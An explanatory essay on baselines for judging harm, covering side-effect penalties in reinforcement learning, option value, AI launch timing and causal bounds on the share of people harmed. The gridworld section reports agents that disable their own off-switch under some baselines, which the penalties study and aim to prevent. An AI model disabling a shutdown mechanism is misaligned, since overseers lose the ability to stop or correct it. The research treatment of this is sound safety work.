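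The formula uses the absolute difference, so it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects to be switched off would lose nearly all its abilities if it did nothing. Disabling the switch therefore counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would allow it. But the measure can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It could choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The penalty would also discourage it from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so.

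Qᵢ is also calculated for an agent that acts optimally afterwards, whereas Q0 is calculated for one that does nothing. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent has two steps to disable its off-switch. If it waits for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so Qᵢ hardly changes. The penalty for disabling the switch on the first step is therefore 1. A comparison with being switched off would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. With an inaction rollout, the agent is switched off in the baseline, so the penalty becomes substantial.

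### Gridworld experiments

Researchers tested these ideas in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five, four of them from earlier work, each with a side effect that the task reward didn't mention. The one with the off-switch was their own. An episode lasted at most 20 steps, and the penalty used 30 random reward functions. Changing only the baseline gave these results:

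| Baseline | Pushing a crate into a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Putting a rescued vase back | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |
| Inaction | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| Stepwise inaction | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

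The stepwise baseline did best, but none of the five worlds contained anything like the open door. Its success with the off-switch also depended on rollouts, since a version that learned without a model of the future disabled the switch. An agent with the stepwise baseline and a penalty only on losses also disabled it.

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three measures of deviation, training each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaging results over 20 runs. In the sushi restaurant, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility interfered under the starting-state baseline but not under the other two. On the conveyor belt with the vase, the stepwise baseline prevented offsetting under every measure. Under the inaction baseline, offsetting depended on details of the measure. If reachability counted only whether the agent could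 get to a state at all, and the penalty counted only losses, the agent did not put the vase back on the belt, because taking it off was reversible and left no penalty to offset. If a longer route counted as a loss, the agent put the vase back.

A third gridworld tested whether the measures could distinguish a small irreversible change from a large one. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The push to the right can't be undone exactly either, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. The crude measure led the agent to push the box into the corner with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility led it to take the longer route.

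These results show what each penalty can achieve under favourable conditions. For every penalty and gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who had that measure wouldn't need the penalty. Designers usually start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

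The 2020 paper returns to the inaction baseline because of the open door example. It replaces the penalty with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, counting only those the agent could also have completed if it had done nothing from the start. In a world without chance, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. An exact version avoided both interference and side effects in all four gridworlds where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A version that estimated the reward with a small neural network could handle the puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the reward. In the sushi restaurant, adding the baseline to this version reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode.

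### Later work

Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021, and researchers have since used parts of it for other purposes. Turner first described attainable utility preservation in a 2018 forum post under the name TurnTrout. In a later review of that post, he restated the idea as penalising an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal, because he had come to see the pursuit of power as the main danger. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also applies a penalty at every step, but bases it on the harm rate instead of lost options. The reward for an action is its outcome minus β times the harm rate, which is measured against a reference action. That action can be fixed in advance or taken from an existing policy.

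*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stepwise difference to study rescue. Its gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and the reward has no term for vats or people. The side-effect penalty is the average loss in Qᵢ compared with the null action, over a set of random reward functions. As in Turner and colleagues' formula, Qᵢ assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards, so the penalty differs from V0(s) − Q0(s, a).

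With this penalty alone, the agent rescued the trapped person in at most 0.3% of episodes in each of the four gridworlds that contained one. The penalty counted smashing the vat as a loss, but not leaving the person inside, because the person was also trapped in the baseline. Tong and colleagues then added a second term, which applies the same Qᵢ to the trapped person's position and counts gains as well as losses. The agent had learned from its own experience that falling into a vat ends all movement, so the second term counted freeing someone as a large gain, and the agent rescued the person in at least 99.5% of episodes. In the simplest of the four gridworlds, an agent with neither term had already rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes, because the occupied vat stood on the shortest path to the goal.

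## Delay as the baseline

A government that doesn't start a dam this year can usually start it next year. Inaction baselines leave this out because they treat doing nothing as permanent. Someone who waits can still decide never to act, so waiting is worth at least as much as never acting, and it is worth more if something learned in the meantime could change the decision. An action's harm delta is therefore at least as large against delay as against doing nothing.

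### How long to wait, and what to do afterwards

Anyone who uses delay as the baseline has to decide how long the wait lasts and what the agent does when it ends. If the wait lasts T periods and the agent then makes the best available choice,

value of delay = E[max over a of E[value of taking a after T periods | what the agent knows by then]]

The inner average is an option's expected value given the information that has arrived, the maximum is the value of the best option, and the outer average covers what the agent might learn. Subtracting the expected value of acting now from the result gives the harm delta against delay.

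For the dam, where starting now is worth 20, the result depends heavily on how the government responds to the news:

| What the government does after one period | Value of waiting | Harm delta of starting now |
|---|---|---|
| Builds only if the news is good | 45 | +25 |
| Builds on good news, and half the time on bad news | 31.5 | +11.5 |
| Builds whatever the news | 18 | −2 |
| Never builds | 0 | −20 |

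The figure of +25 depends on the government acting on what it learns. A ministry that has already hired the engineers may go ahead whatever it learns, and comparing an early start with an ideal delay would then overstate the harm of starting early.

The value of waiting also depends on the length of the delay. If the news takes n periods to arrive, waiting is worth 50 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 21.5 for eight periods and 19.4 for nine, so a government that would have to wait nine periods does better to start now.

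### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered land that a developer can build on now or later but can never restore. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he and generations of other analysts had replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages. His later derivation shows that this leaves out part of the value of waiting.

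Suppose the land stays wild in the first period. In the second, preserving it will be worth P and developing it will be worth D. Nobody knows either number yet, but both will be known when the second period begins. Someone who expects to learn them values the second period at E[max(P, D)]. Someone who chooses now, on the averages alone, values it at max(E[P], E[D]). The difference is the quasi-option value:

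quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

The difference can't be negative. In every possible case, max(P, D) is at least as large as both P and D, so its average is at least as large as the average of either. The difference is zero only if one option is at least as good as the other in every case, so that no news could improve the decision.

Developing the land in the first period leaves no later choice, so learning adds nothing to the value of developing. An analyst who ignores learning therefore undervalues preservation but not development, and will approve too many irreversible projects. For the dam, P is 0 and D is either 90 or −54 after discounting. The two terms are 45 and 18, so the quasi-option value is the difference, 27.

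The word "quasi" distinguishes quasi-option value from an older notion of option value, which, as Fisher explains, comes from people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value exists even for someone who cares only about average outcomes.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that it also differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, although one bounds the other. News about the dam is worth 27 to a government that has committed to waiting, because it raises the value of waiting from 18 to 45. The prospect of news is worth only 25 to a government that is still free to start, because without it the government would start now and get 20.

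The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, notes in its account of cost-benefit analysis that the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. The argument is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing when a developer can choose how much land to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, adds that the prospect of learning may not favour flexibility if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

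### Real options

Business economists reached a similar result separately. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) pointed out that firms can't undo most of their investments but can put them off until they know more about prices and costs. In a 1994 book, Pindyck and Avinash Dixit compared such an investment to a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Economists call this the real options approach.

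Their simplest model, as Fisher describes it, is a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000 to build and a widget sells for 100 now. Next year, the price will change permanently to either 150 or 50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected sales are worth 1,100 today, so building now gives an expected profit of 100. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises, when the factory will be worth 1,650 and the profit will be 650. Because the chance of this is one half, waiting gives an expected profit of about 295 after discounting by a year. The option to postpone is worth the difference between the two expected profits, about 195.

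Fisher argued that this option value and quasi-option value were formally equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. His subtraction works only if waiting is better than acting now even for someone who expects to learn nothing. For the dam, waiting without news is worth 18 and starting now is worth 20, so this condition fails. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 45 − 20 = 25, and the quasi-option value is 45 − 18 = 27.

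Mensink and Requate split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the quasi-option value and a postponement value that has nothing to do with learning. For the dam:

| Part | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 45 − 18 | +27 |
| Effect of delay without information | 18 − 20 | −2 |
| Harm delta of starting now, against delay | 45 − 20 | +25 |

Waiting gains 27, which is half of the discounted loss of 54 that good information lets the government avoid. It loses 2, a tenth of the project's expected value, because the project arrives a period late. Starting now is therefore harmful compared with waiting.

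Dixit and Pindyck's value can differ from the harm delta against delay. If success were worth only 50, starting now would be worth −5 and waiting 22.5, so the harm delta would be 27.5. Dixit and Pindyck's value would be 22.5, because it excludes the loss of 5 avoided by waiting, which the government could also avoid by never building. Their value is also never below zero, while the harm delta is negative when acting now is better than waiting.

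Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, turns the decomposition into a rule for when to act. The ordinary rule is to go ahead if a project's net present value, its expected value compared with never doing it, is positive. Traeger's rule is to go ahead now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

where the simple option value is what the chance to go ahead later would be worth without any new information. For the dam, 20 is less than 27 + 18, so the government should wait.

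The simple option value is easy to forget. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its net present value is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the quasi-option value is 0.45, and someone who compared only these two figures would go ahead. But adding the simple option value of 0.9 makes waiting worth 1.35, so going ahead now has a harm delta of 0.35. Waiting is better whenever the discount factor is above two-thirds.

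### Deciding first what can't wait

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study longer sequences of decisions in which information improves while options disappear. They compare three values for the actions that will still be available at the next stage. For the dam, these are 20 for acting now, 18 for choosing now but acting later, and 45 for choosing and acting after the news. The information gain is the third value minus the second. They also set a delay cost c, an upper limit on what the agent could lose by postponing any one of these actions. Then

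value of waiting for the news − value of acting now ≥ information gain − c

For the dam, c can be as low as 2, which again gives 27 − 2 = 25. If c is no larger than the information gain, the agent loses nothing by considering only the options that are about to expire, including the option to end the stage and wait for the news. If c is larger, waiting may still be better because c is a worst case, so the agent has to compare each lasting option with the best expiring one and keep those that do better.

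Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulated business that orders stock on Mondays and Thursdays. A cheap supplier stops taking orders before an updated demand forecast arrives, and a more expensive, flexible supplier takes orders on both days. At first, the flexible supplier charged the same on both days, so deferring orders to it added no cost. Learning systems that had to defer these orders scored 132.5 points more on average than systems that could place them at any time.

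The researchers then added a surcharge for late orders. An exact calculation showed that some situations require ordering early from the flexible supplier once the surcharge reaches about 0.539 per unit. The trained systems roughly matched this result. Those allowed to keep the potentially useful early orders did slightly worse than always deferring at surcharges of 0 and 0.5, but better at 1 and above, with an advantage of 22.28 at a surcharge of 3.

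Deferral helped in these tests partly because it made the problem easier to learn. At a surcharge of 1, always deferring lowered the best achievable value by 2.6, but systems trained under that restriction scored 209.9 more than unrestricted ones. The exact values are therefore better evidence than the scores of how much waiting is worth.

### When waiting is worth less

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* objects that people often argue for delay as if it had no downside. Delay can be better than acting now only if the agent will know more later or the action will become more valuable. Meanwhile, the benefits may shrink and the opportunity may pass. If there is a probability p that the dam's site will no longer be available after one period, waiting is worth 45 × (1 − p), which is less than 20 when p is above 5/9.

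The news may also be unreliable. If a survey is right with probability r, the dam is worth 160r − 60 on average after a favourable result. Waiting for the survey is worth 72r − 27 if the government would cancel the project after an unfavourable result. Starting now is better unless the survey is right more than about 65% of the time. If it is right less than 62.5% of the time, the government would build whatever the result, so the information is worthless and waiting lowers the expected value by 2.

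Some information comes only from acting. Doctors can't learn how a new drug affects people without giving it to someone, and if building the dam were the only way to discover its true value, the government would learn nothing by waiting a year. A small trial may then be a better baseline than delay, because it produces information without committing everyone.

The forum post also argues that reversibility is a matter of degree, since effects can fade on their own or people can partly undo them. Suppose the government could restore the valley after a failure, reducing the total loss from 60 to L. Starting now would then be worth 50 − L/2, which is more than the 45 from waiting only if L is below 10. Delay can therefore be the better choice even when a loss is partly reversible, but the case for it weakens as the loss becomes easier to repair.

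Waiting can also harm other people. If towns that need the dam's water lose more than 25 during the extra period, starting now is better overall, even though the government gives up information worth 27. The people harmed by waiting may not be those the information protects. A delay baseline therefore has to include everything that happens during the wait, not only the project's own returns.

### Delay without end

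Once the news about the dam arrives, the government has no reason to wait again. If the news is good, another period of delay would reduce the dam's value from 100 to 90. In other decisions, the reason to wait never goes away. Suppose a case of wine is worth 100 and gains 12% a year, while its owner discounts the future at 10%. Selling it today has a harm delta of about 1.8 against waiting one more year, and waiting another year is still better every year after that. A precautionary rule against any action with a positive harm delta would stop the owner from ever selling, so the owner would never earn anything from the wine.

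According to *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), an agent should wait while a reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates become equal. If both rates are constant and growth is faster, there is no best time to act. If the reward grows by a fixed amount each year, its growth rate falls, and at a discount rate of 5% the best time to collect it is after 20 years.

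The rule reverses for losses, so an agent who minimises the discounted loss should postpone it for as long as it grows more slowly than the discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt note that if the loss always grows more slowly, the agent postpones it forever, which they call "a seemingly 'rational' but ruinous course". Suppose cleaning up a polluted site costs 100 today and the cost rises by 3% a year. In a century, the bill will be about 1,920, which at a discount rate of 5% is equivalent to less than 15 today. Cleaning up now therefore has a harm delta of about 85 compared with waiting a century.

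A growing loss has a best date only if its growth rate rises over time. If the rate starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point each year, it reaches the 5% discount rate after ten years, which is the best time to take the loss. Tannira and Bettencourt also consider people who dread a loss while they wait for it. If the harm from dread each year, as a share of a fixed loss, exceeds the discount rate, it is best to take the loss at once.

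Fixing the length of the delay in advance prevents the comparison from starting again every year. The wine's owner could choose to sell after 30 years, when the wine will be worth about 172 in today's terms. But this doesn't help with the polluted site, where a longer delay always looks better. The discount rate is at fault, because it makes a much larger bill for somebody else count as a smaller one.

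### Postponing superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to AI that would far surpass human abilities. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such an AI could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

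In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to one-third.

This model compares launching now with never launching. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of failure, safety research cuts that risk by a fifth each year, and 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80% to 84%, a proportional gain of 5%, which outweighs the 2.5% of lives lost. A fourth year of waiting would add only 2.3%, less than the 2.5% lost, so the best delay is three years.

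Launching now gives an average of 1,120 years of life, and launching after a three-year delay gives about 1,168. The harm delta of launching now is therefore −1,080 years per person compared with never launching, but about +48 compared with delaying. The sign changes, as it did for the dam, and a reader who saw only the 97% figure would miss this.

In Bostrom's model of delay, the best wait before launch is usually less than ten years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress usually does too, because waiting achieves little.

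Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, calls this an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent under present circumstances. Other critics object that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. If medicine lowered the death rate in the example to 1% a year, the best delay would be seven years instead of three. Bostrom also leaves future generations out of this analysis. He notes that his earlier work, which included them, could justify very long delays if they lowered the risk of extinction.

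Readers have also argued about whether a pause in AI development would harm the patients who die before a cure arrives. Some compare the pause to forcibly stopping a surgeon from operating. Others answer that the disease kills these patients, and that nobody would sue a scientist for retiring a year before discovering the cure. They object that calling the pause harmful treats rapid development as the baseline without arguing for it.

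Much of this dispute is about who is acting. If a regulator does nothing, companies will launch, so the regulator's baseline is an immediate launch and its action is the pause. A company that does nothing won't launch, so its action is the launch. In the example, the pause has a harm delta of −48 years per person compared with launching now, so it helps people on average. But about 7% of people die during the three-year pause. If every launch that would succeed today would also succeed later, the pause has a gross harm of about 82 years per person and a gross benefit of about 130.

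The critics are right that a scientist who retires doesn't harm patients in the way that someone who steals their medicine does. A government that forbids others to develop a cure is more like the thief, because the patients would have had the cure if the government hadn't intervened.

### Withholding AI models

A company that delays its own action doesn't necessarily delay anyone else's. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this problem for open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download and no company can recall. Withholding a model is meant to slow attackers and give defenders time to prepare, but states and criminal groups may steal the model, copy it through its public service or use a foreign alternative. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's software often have none of these options.

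Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate. Withholding gives attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders. In his baseline case, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43. After one year, the attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute, compared with 50% for defenders. Releasing the model would therefore add 39 percentage points to the attackers' chance of access and 50 to the defenders'.

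This isn't enough to justify release. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, would gain almost the full benefit of the model, and nobody could withdraw the released copies. Commey adds a separate term for the losses that persist as a result. He compares controlled access, a period of access for selected defenders before public release, open release with safeguards, and open release with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of assumptions considered. The acquisition times are also assumed rather than measured, so Commey's model shows what a company would need to find out before it could treat withholding as a safe baseline.

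Giving defenders early access seems to combine the advantages of waiting and acting, but it works only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and public release follows after a time τ, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need six months on average and public release also comes after six months. With Commey's rate for attackers, the probability that defenders finish before attackers succeed or the release happens is about 52%. Postponing the release indefinitely would raise it only to 68%, because attackers would keep searching in the meantime.

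## Estimating expectations over future states

The calculations so far have taken the two expected values as known. In practice someone has to estimate them, and only one of the two futures happens. A patient who takes a drug this month can't also go without it, so nobody observes the difference the drug makes to that patient.

### What a randomised trial can show

A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing two groups that random assignment makes similar on average. If 50% of untreated patients survive and 80% of treated patients do, the estimated harm delta of treating is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The typical sampling error of this estimate is about 6 percentage points with 100 patients in each group and about 0.6 percentage points with 10,000.

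As the two treatments with the same survival rate showed, the trial says much less about how many patients the treatment kills. Let h be the share who would survive without treatment but die with it. All of these patients are among the 50% who survive untreated, and all are among the 20% who die when treated, so h is at most 20%. It could also be zero, if everyone who dies on the treatment would have died anyway. In general, if S_b is the survival rate under the baseline and S_a the rate under the action,

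max(0, S_b − S_a) ≤ h ≤ min(S_b, 1 − S_a)

The lower limit is above zero only when the action reduces survival, because some people must then die who would otherwise have lived. With survival rates of 50% and 80%, every value of h from 0 to 20% fits the results equally well. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty doesn't come from sampling error. Statisticians say the trial identifies the harm delta but only partially identifies the share harmed.

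Sawant and Stensrud warn that when there are more than two outcomes, such ranges are often too wide to show whether a treatment helps more people than it harms.

Information about the patients can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible limits given everything recorded about people before treatment. Suppose that half the patients in the trial are frail, and 10% of them survive untreated and 80% treated. The other half are robust, and 90% of them survive untreated and 80% treated. The overall survival rates are still 50% and 80%, but the treatment harms between 0 and 10% of frail patients and between 10% and 20% of robust ones, so the overall share harmed is between 5% and 15%. Kallus also considers a policy that gives each group whatever is best for it on average. In this example, the policy treats only the frail, which raises overall survival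 to 85% and harms at most 5% of patients.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) is a bachelor's thesis that compares methods for finding such bounds. It describes a hypothetical educational programme that has almost no average effect but helps between 12% and 23% of students. If the only outcomes are passing and failing, the programme must harm about as many students as it helps.

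A trial alone could not produce the figure of 12%, because equal pass rates are compatible with the programme affecting nobody, but adding records of what people do when they choose for themselves could. Suppose that 60% of students pass in each group of the trial, but 72% of similar students pass when they decide for themselves whether to join. Then at least 72% of students would pass either with the programme or without it. Only 60% pass with it, so at least 12% would pass only without it. By the same reasoning, at least 12% would pass only with it.

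### Assumptions that narrow the range

If we could assume that a treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise live, h would be zero and the problem would disappear. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) compares a strong assumption of this kind with a weaker one. It studies software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and requires them to choose from it. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shortlist.

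One strong assumption is that an expert who finds the right answer in a long list would also find it in any shorter list that contains it. Software that shortens the list can then do harm only by leaving the right answer out. Researchers can count these cases by watching experts work alone, before anyone uses the software. But the assumption concerns what the same expert would do in two situations at once, so no experiment can confirm it.

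The weaker assumption is that shortening the list never lowers the experts' success rate as long as the right answer stays on it. An experiment can test this assumption, but the assumption only gives a range for how often the software does harm. Suppose experts working alone are right 80% of the time, and the shortlist omits the right answer in 5% of cases, including 4% in which the expert would have been right. Under the strong assumption, the software does harm in exactly 4% of cases. Under the weaker one, it does harm in 4% to 23%. The upper limit is higher because experts working alone would also be wrong in 19% of cases where the right answer is on the shortlist. With the software, they would make no more mistakes than that when the right answer is listed, but the mistakes might all fall in cases they would have gotten right alone.

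A precise figure requires an assumption that nobody can check. Maringgele cites the economist Charles Manski for this trade-off, and recommends starting with weak assumptions and showing how much each additional assumption narrows the range of estimates.

### Harm by separate routes

*Path-specific harm decomposition* examines how a treatment harms people as well as how many it harms. A drug might improve a patient's health directly but also worsen it by causing toxicity. The direct route harms a patient if the drug would leave them worse off even if toxicity stayed at its level under standard care. The indirect route harms them if the change in toxicity leaves them worse off.

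The shares of people harmed by each route don't add up to the share harmed overall. Suppose the direct route lowers health by one unit for half the population and the indirect route raises it by one unit, while for the other half the effects are reversed. Each route then harms half the population, but the share harmed overall is zero.

The paper applies this to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered housing vouchers to low-income families by lottery. The vouchers improved adults' mental health on average, but the paper concludes that the offer harmed at least 27% of participants by routes other than a change in neighbourhood poverty. It can only place the share harmed through neighbourhood poverty between 0 and 97%.

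The 27% figure needs caution. A simpler estimator gives a minimum of about 12% from the same data, and both figures count anyone whose score on a distress scale would be even slightly worse. Separating the routes also assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the neighbourhood where people end up and their mental health. The lottery doesn't guarantee this, because it assigned vouchers rather than neighbourhoods.

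### What behaviour reveals about an agent's expectations

An observer faces a similar limit when estimating how much harm an AI system expects from its own decisions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes that the system's internal model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the setting where the system was observed. From those results, the observer can calculate the harm delta the system expects. The expected gross harm also depends on which outcomes the internal model pairs together for the same person, and behaviour doesn't reveal that.

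If the system estimates that 50% of patients would survive under the default and 80% under its chosen treatment, the expected gross harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The formula printed in the paper gives 0.3 to 0.5, which is the range for the share of patients who would survive either way, so it can't be right for the paper's own definition of harm.

The same paper shows why even good data from one setting may not settle the harm delta in another. In its example, a medical AI system knows exactly how two treatments work in its present patients. Treatment A succeeds in 60% of them and treatment B in 40%. Doctors then want to use the system for people who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two models fit all the existing data perfectly but disagree about these new patients:

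| Model | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds | Harm delta of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | −0.6 |
| Second | 40% | 80% | +0.4 |

Across all the models that fit the data, the harm delta of A ranges from −0.8 to +0.4. Observing more of the original patients wouldn't narrow this range, but a trial that included the second drug would.

### Horizon and discounting

Most decisions have not been tested in a trial, so the estimate comes from a model that predicts the state of the world step by step. The first choice is how many steps to predict. Predicting too few can leave out harms, which often come later than benefits.

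Suppose a mine would earn 1 a year for 30 years and then leave a clean-up bill of 40 in year 31. The harm delta of opening it rather than never opening it is −30 over 30 years and +10 over 31 years. Discounting at 5% a year changes the 31-year figure to −6.6, which reverses the sign again, as happened with the economic policy that raised output one year and lowered it the next.

If the two futures can never differ by more than D in any one step, and each step counts for γ times the one before, then the part of the harm delta beyond the first H steps is at most

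γᴴ × D / (1 − γ)

With D = 1 and γ = 0.95, this is about 7.2 after 20 steps and 0.12 after 100. With γ = 0.99, it is still about 37 after 100 steps. An analyst can also stop early and add an estimate of the final state's value. A mine with an unpaid bill then ends year 30 with a large negative value, provided somebody has noticed the bill.

A discount rate may express the view that later effects matter less, or the chance that a project will end early. Analysts also sometimes use one because they distrust distant forecasts. This last use is hard to defend, since it shrinks losses that are sure to happen as well as doubtful ones. For example, some nuclear waste will certainly still be dangerous in a thousand years. If a forecast loss of 40 has an even chance of happening, the right correction is to enter an expected loss of 20, whenever it would occur.

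### Errors that compound

Distant forecasts do deserve distrust, because errors accumulate. Suppose that at each step a model has a probability of at most ε of predicting a different next state from the real one. After t steps, the chance that the predicted history has departed from the real one is at most tε. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, the expected total over H steps can be wrong by at most

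ε × H(H + 1)/2

With an error rate of 1%, the worst-case error is 0.55 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps, and 50.5 out of a possible 100 over 100 steps. Ten times as many steps allow nearly a hundred times as much error. The actual error can be smaller, since many mistakes make little difference to value, but lengthening the horizon can still make an estimate worse, even though it includes consequences that a short forecast would miss.

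Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the errors they share. If a model overestimates the harvest by 5 tonnes both with and without a new dam, its estimate of the difference is still right. But an error about the dam's effect on the harvest remains in the harm delta. Such errors are also harder to avoid, because there are usually many records of life without the dam and few or none of life with it.

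### Simulating both futures with the same chance events

If the model includes chance, each simulated run gives a different result, and the analyst has to average many runs. It helps to pair each run of the baseline with a run of the action. The analyst draws one list of chance events, such as each year's weather and electricity price, runs both the baseline and the action with it, and subtracts one result from the other. The analyst then repeats this with new lists. Specialists in simulation call this method common random numbers.

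Suppose that the value of each future has a standard deviation of 10, which measures how widely single runs scatter around their average. If ρ is the correlation between the two,

standard deviation of the difference = √(10² + 10² − 2 × ρ × 10 × 10)

Independent runs have a correlation of 0, so the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs is 14.1. If sharing the chance events raises the correlation to 0.95, the standard deviation falls to 3.2. The analyst then needs about 40 pairs of runs instead of 800 to estimate the harm delta with a typical sampling error of 0.5.

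Each random number has to represent the same event in both simulations. If the action uses one extra number in the first year, every later number may be assigned to the wrong event, and pairing the simulations no longer helps. Pairing also helps less over long horizons in a chaotic system, where the two histories soon have little in common even if they start with the same weather.

The way runs are paired doesn't change the average difference between them, so for the harm delta it affects only the number of runs needed. For gross harm, the pairing is an assumption about the world. Suppose a program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each patient, and untreated patients survive if u is below 0.5. If treated patients survive when u is below 0.8, the treatment kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. If they survive when u is above 0.2, the treatment kills 20% of all patients, all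 of whom would have lived without it. In both versions, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive treated. A simulation can therefore give an exact figure for the share harmed that reflects only the programmer's choice of pairing.

### The optimiser's curse

An agent that estimates the harm delta of several actions and picks the lowest will usually pick one that is more harmful than estimated. This happens even if each estimate is right on average, because an action is more likely to come out lowest when its harm is underestimated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

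Suppose that every available action has a true harm delta of zero and that the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate is then −8.5 on average with 3 actions, −15.4 with 10, and −25.1 with 100. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate therefore expects more benefit as it considers more options, even though none of them has any.

The curse matters most when a rule depends on the sign of the estimated harm delta. Suppose each action has a true delta of +10 and a 16% chance of looking harmless. With ten such actions, there is an 82% chance that at least one looks harmless. An error in the baseline's value shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it can't favour one action over another, but it can make all of them look harmless at once.

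The standard correction pulls each estimate towards what similar actions usually turn out to do. If true harm deltas are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate's error is also normal with a standard deviation of σ, then

corrected harm delta = estimate × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

With τ = 5 and σ = 10, an estimate of −20 becomes −4. The correction can also change the ranking of actions. With σ = 5, an estimate of −10 becomes −5, so the action that looked half as beneficial is now the better choice. Running new simulations of the chosen action also removes the error that comes from unlucky runs, but not the error that comes from mistakes in the model, because the new runs repeat those mistakes.

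A delay baseline adds a second effect in the opposite direction. The value of waiting depends on the best option once the news arrives, so the analyst has to take a maximum within the calculation. If noise makes the options look more different than they are, the estimate includes gains that the later choice wouldn't deliver. This overstates the value of waiting, and therefore the harm of acting now.

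### The distant future

All these methods assume that we can predict effects up to some horizon. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that most effects of our actions fall beyond it. Even trivial acts can change when people meet and conceive children, and therefore who will exist. Those people affect others in turn, for as long as there are people. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman concluded that because we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects, we have almost no idea which acts have the best consequences overall.

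This is a serious problem for claims about harm that has occurred. We can't know whether the world would have gone better if the bandit had killed her. The harm delta seems to avoid the problem because it depends only on expected values. The bandit had no more reason to think her descendants would include a tyrant than someone who stops one. If every remote consequence of sparing her is matched by an equally likely and equally large consequence of killing her, the remote effects cancel in expectation, leaving only the foreseeable ones.

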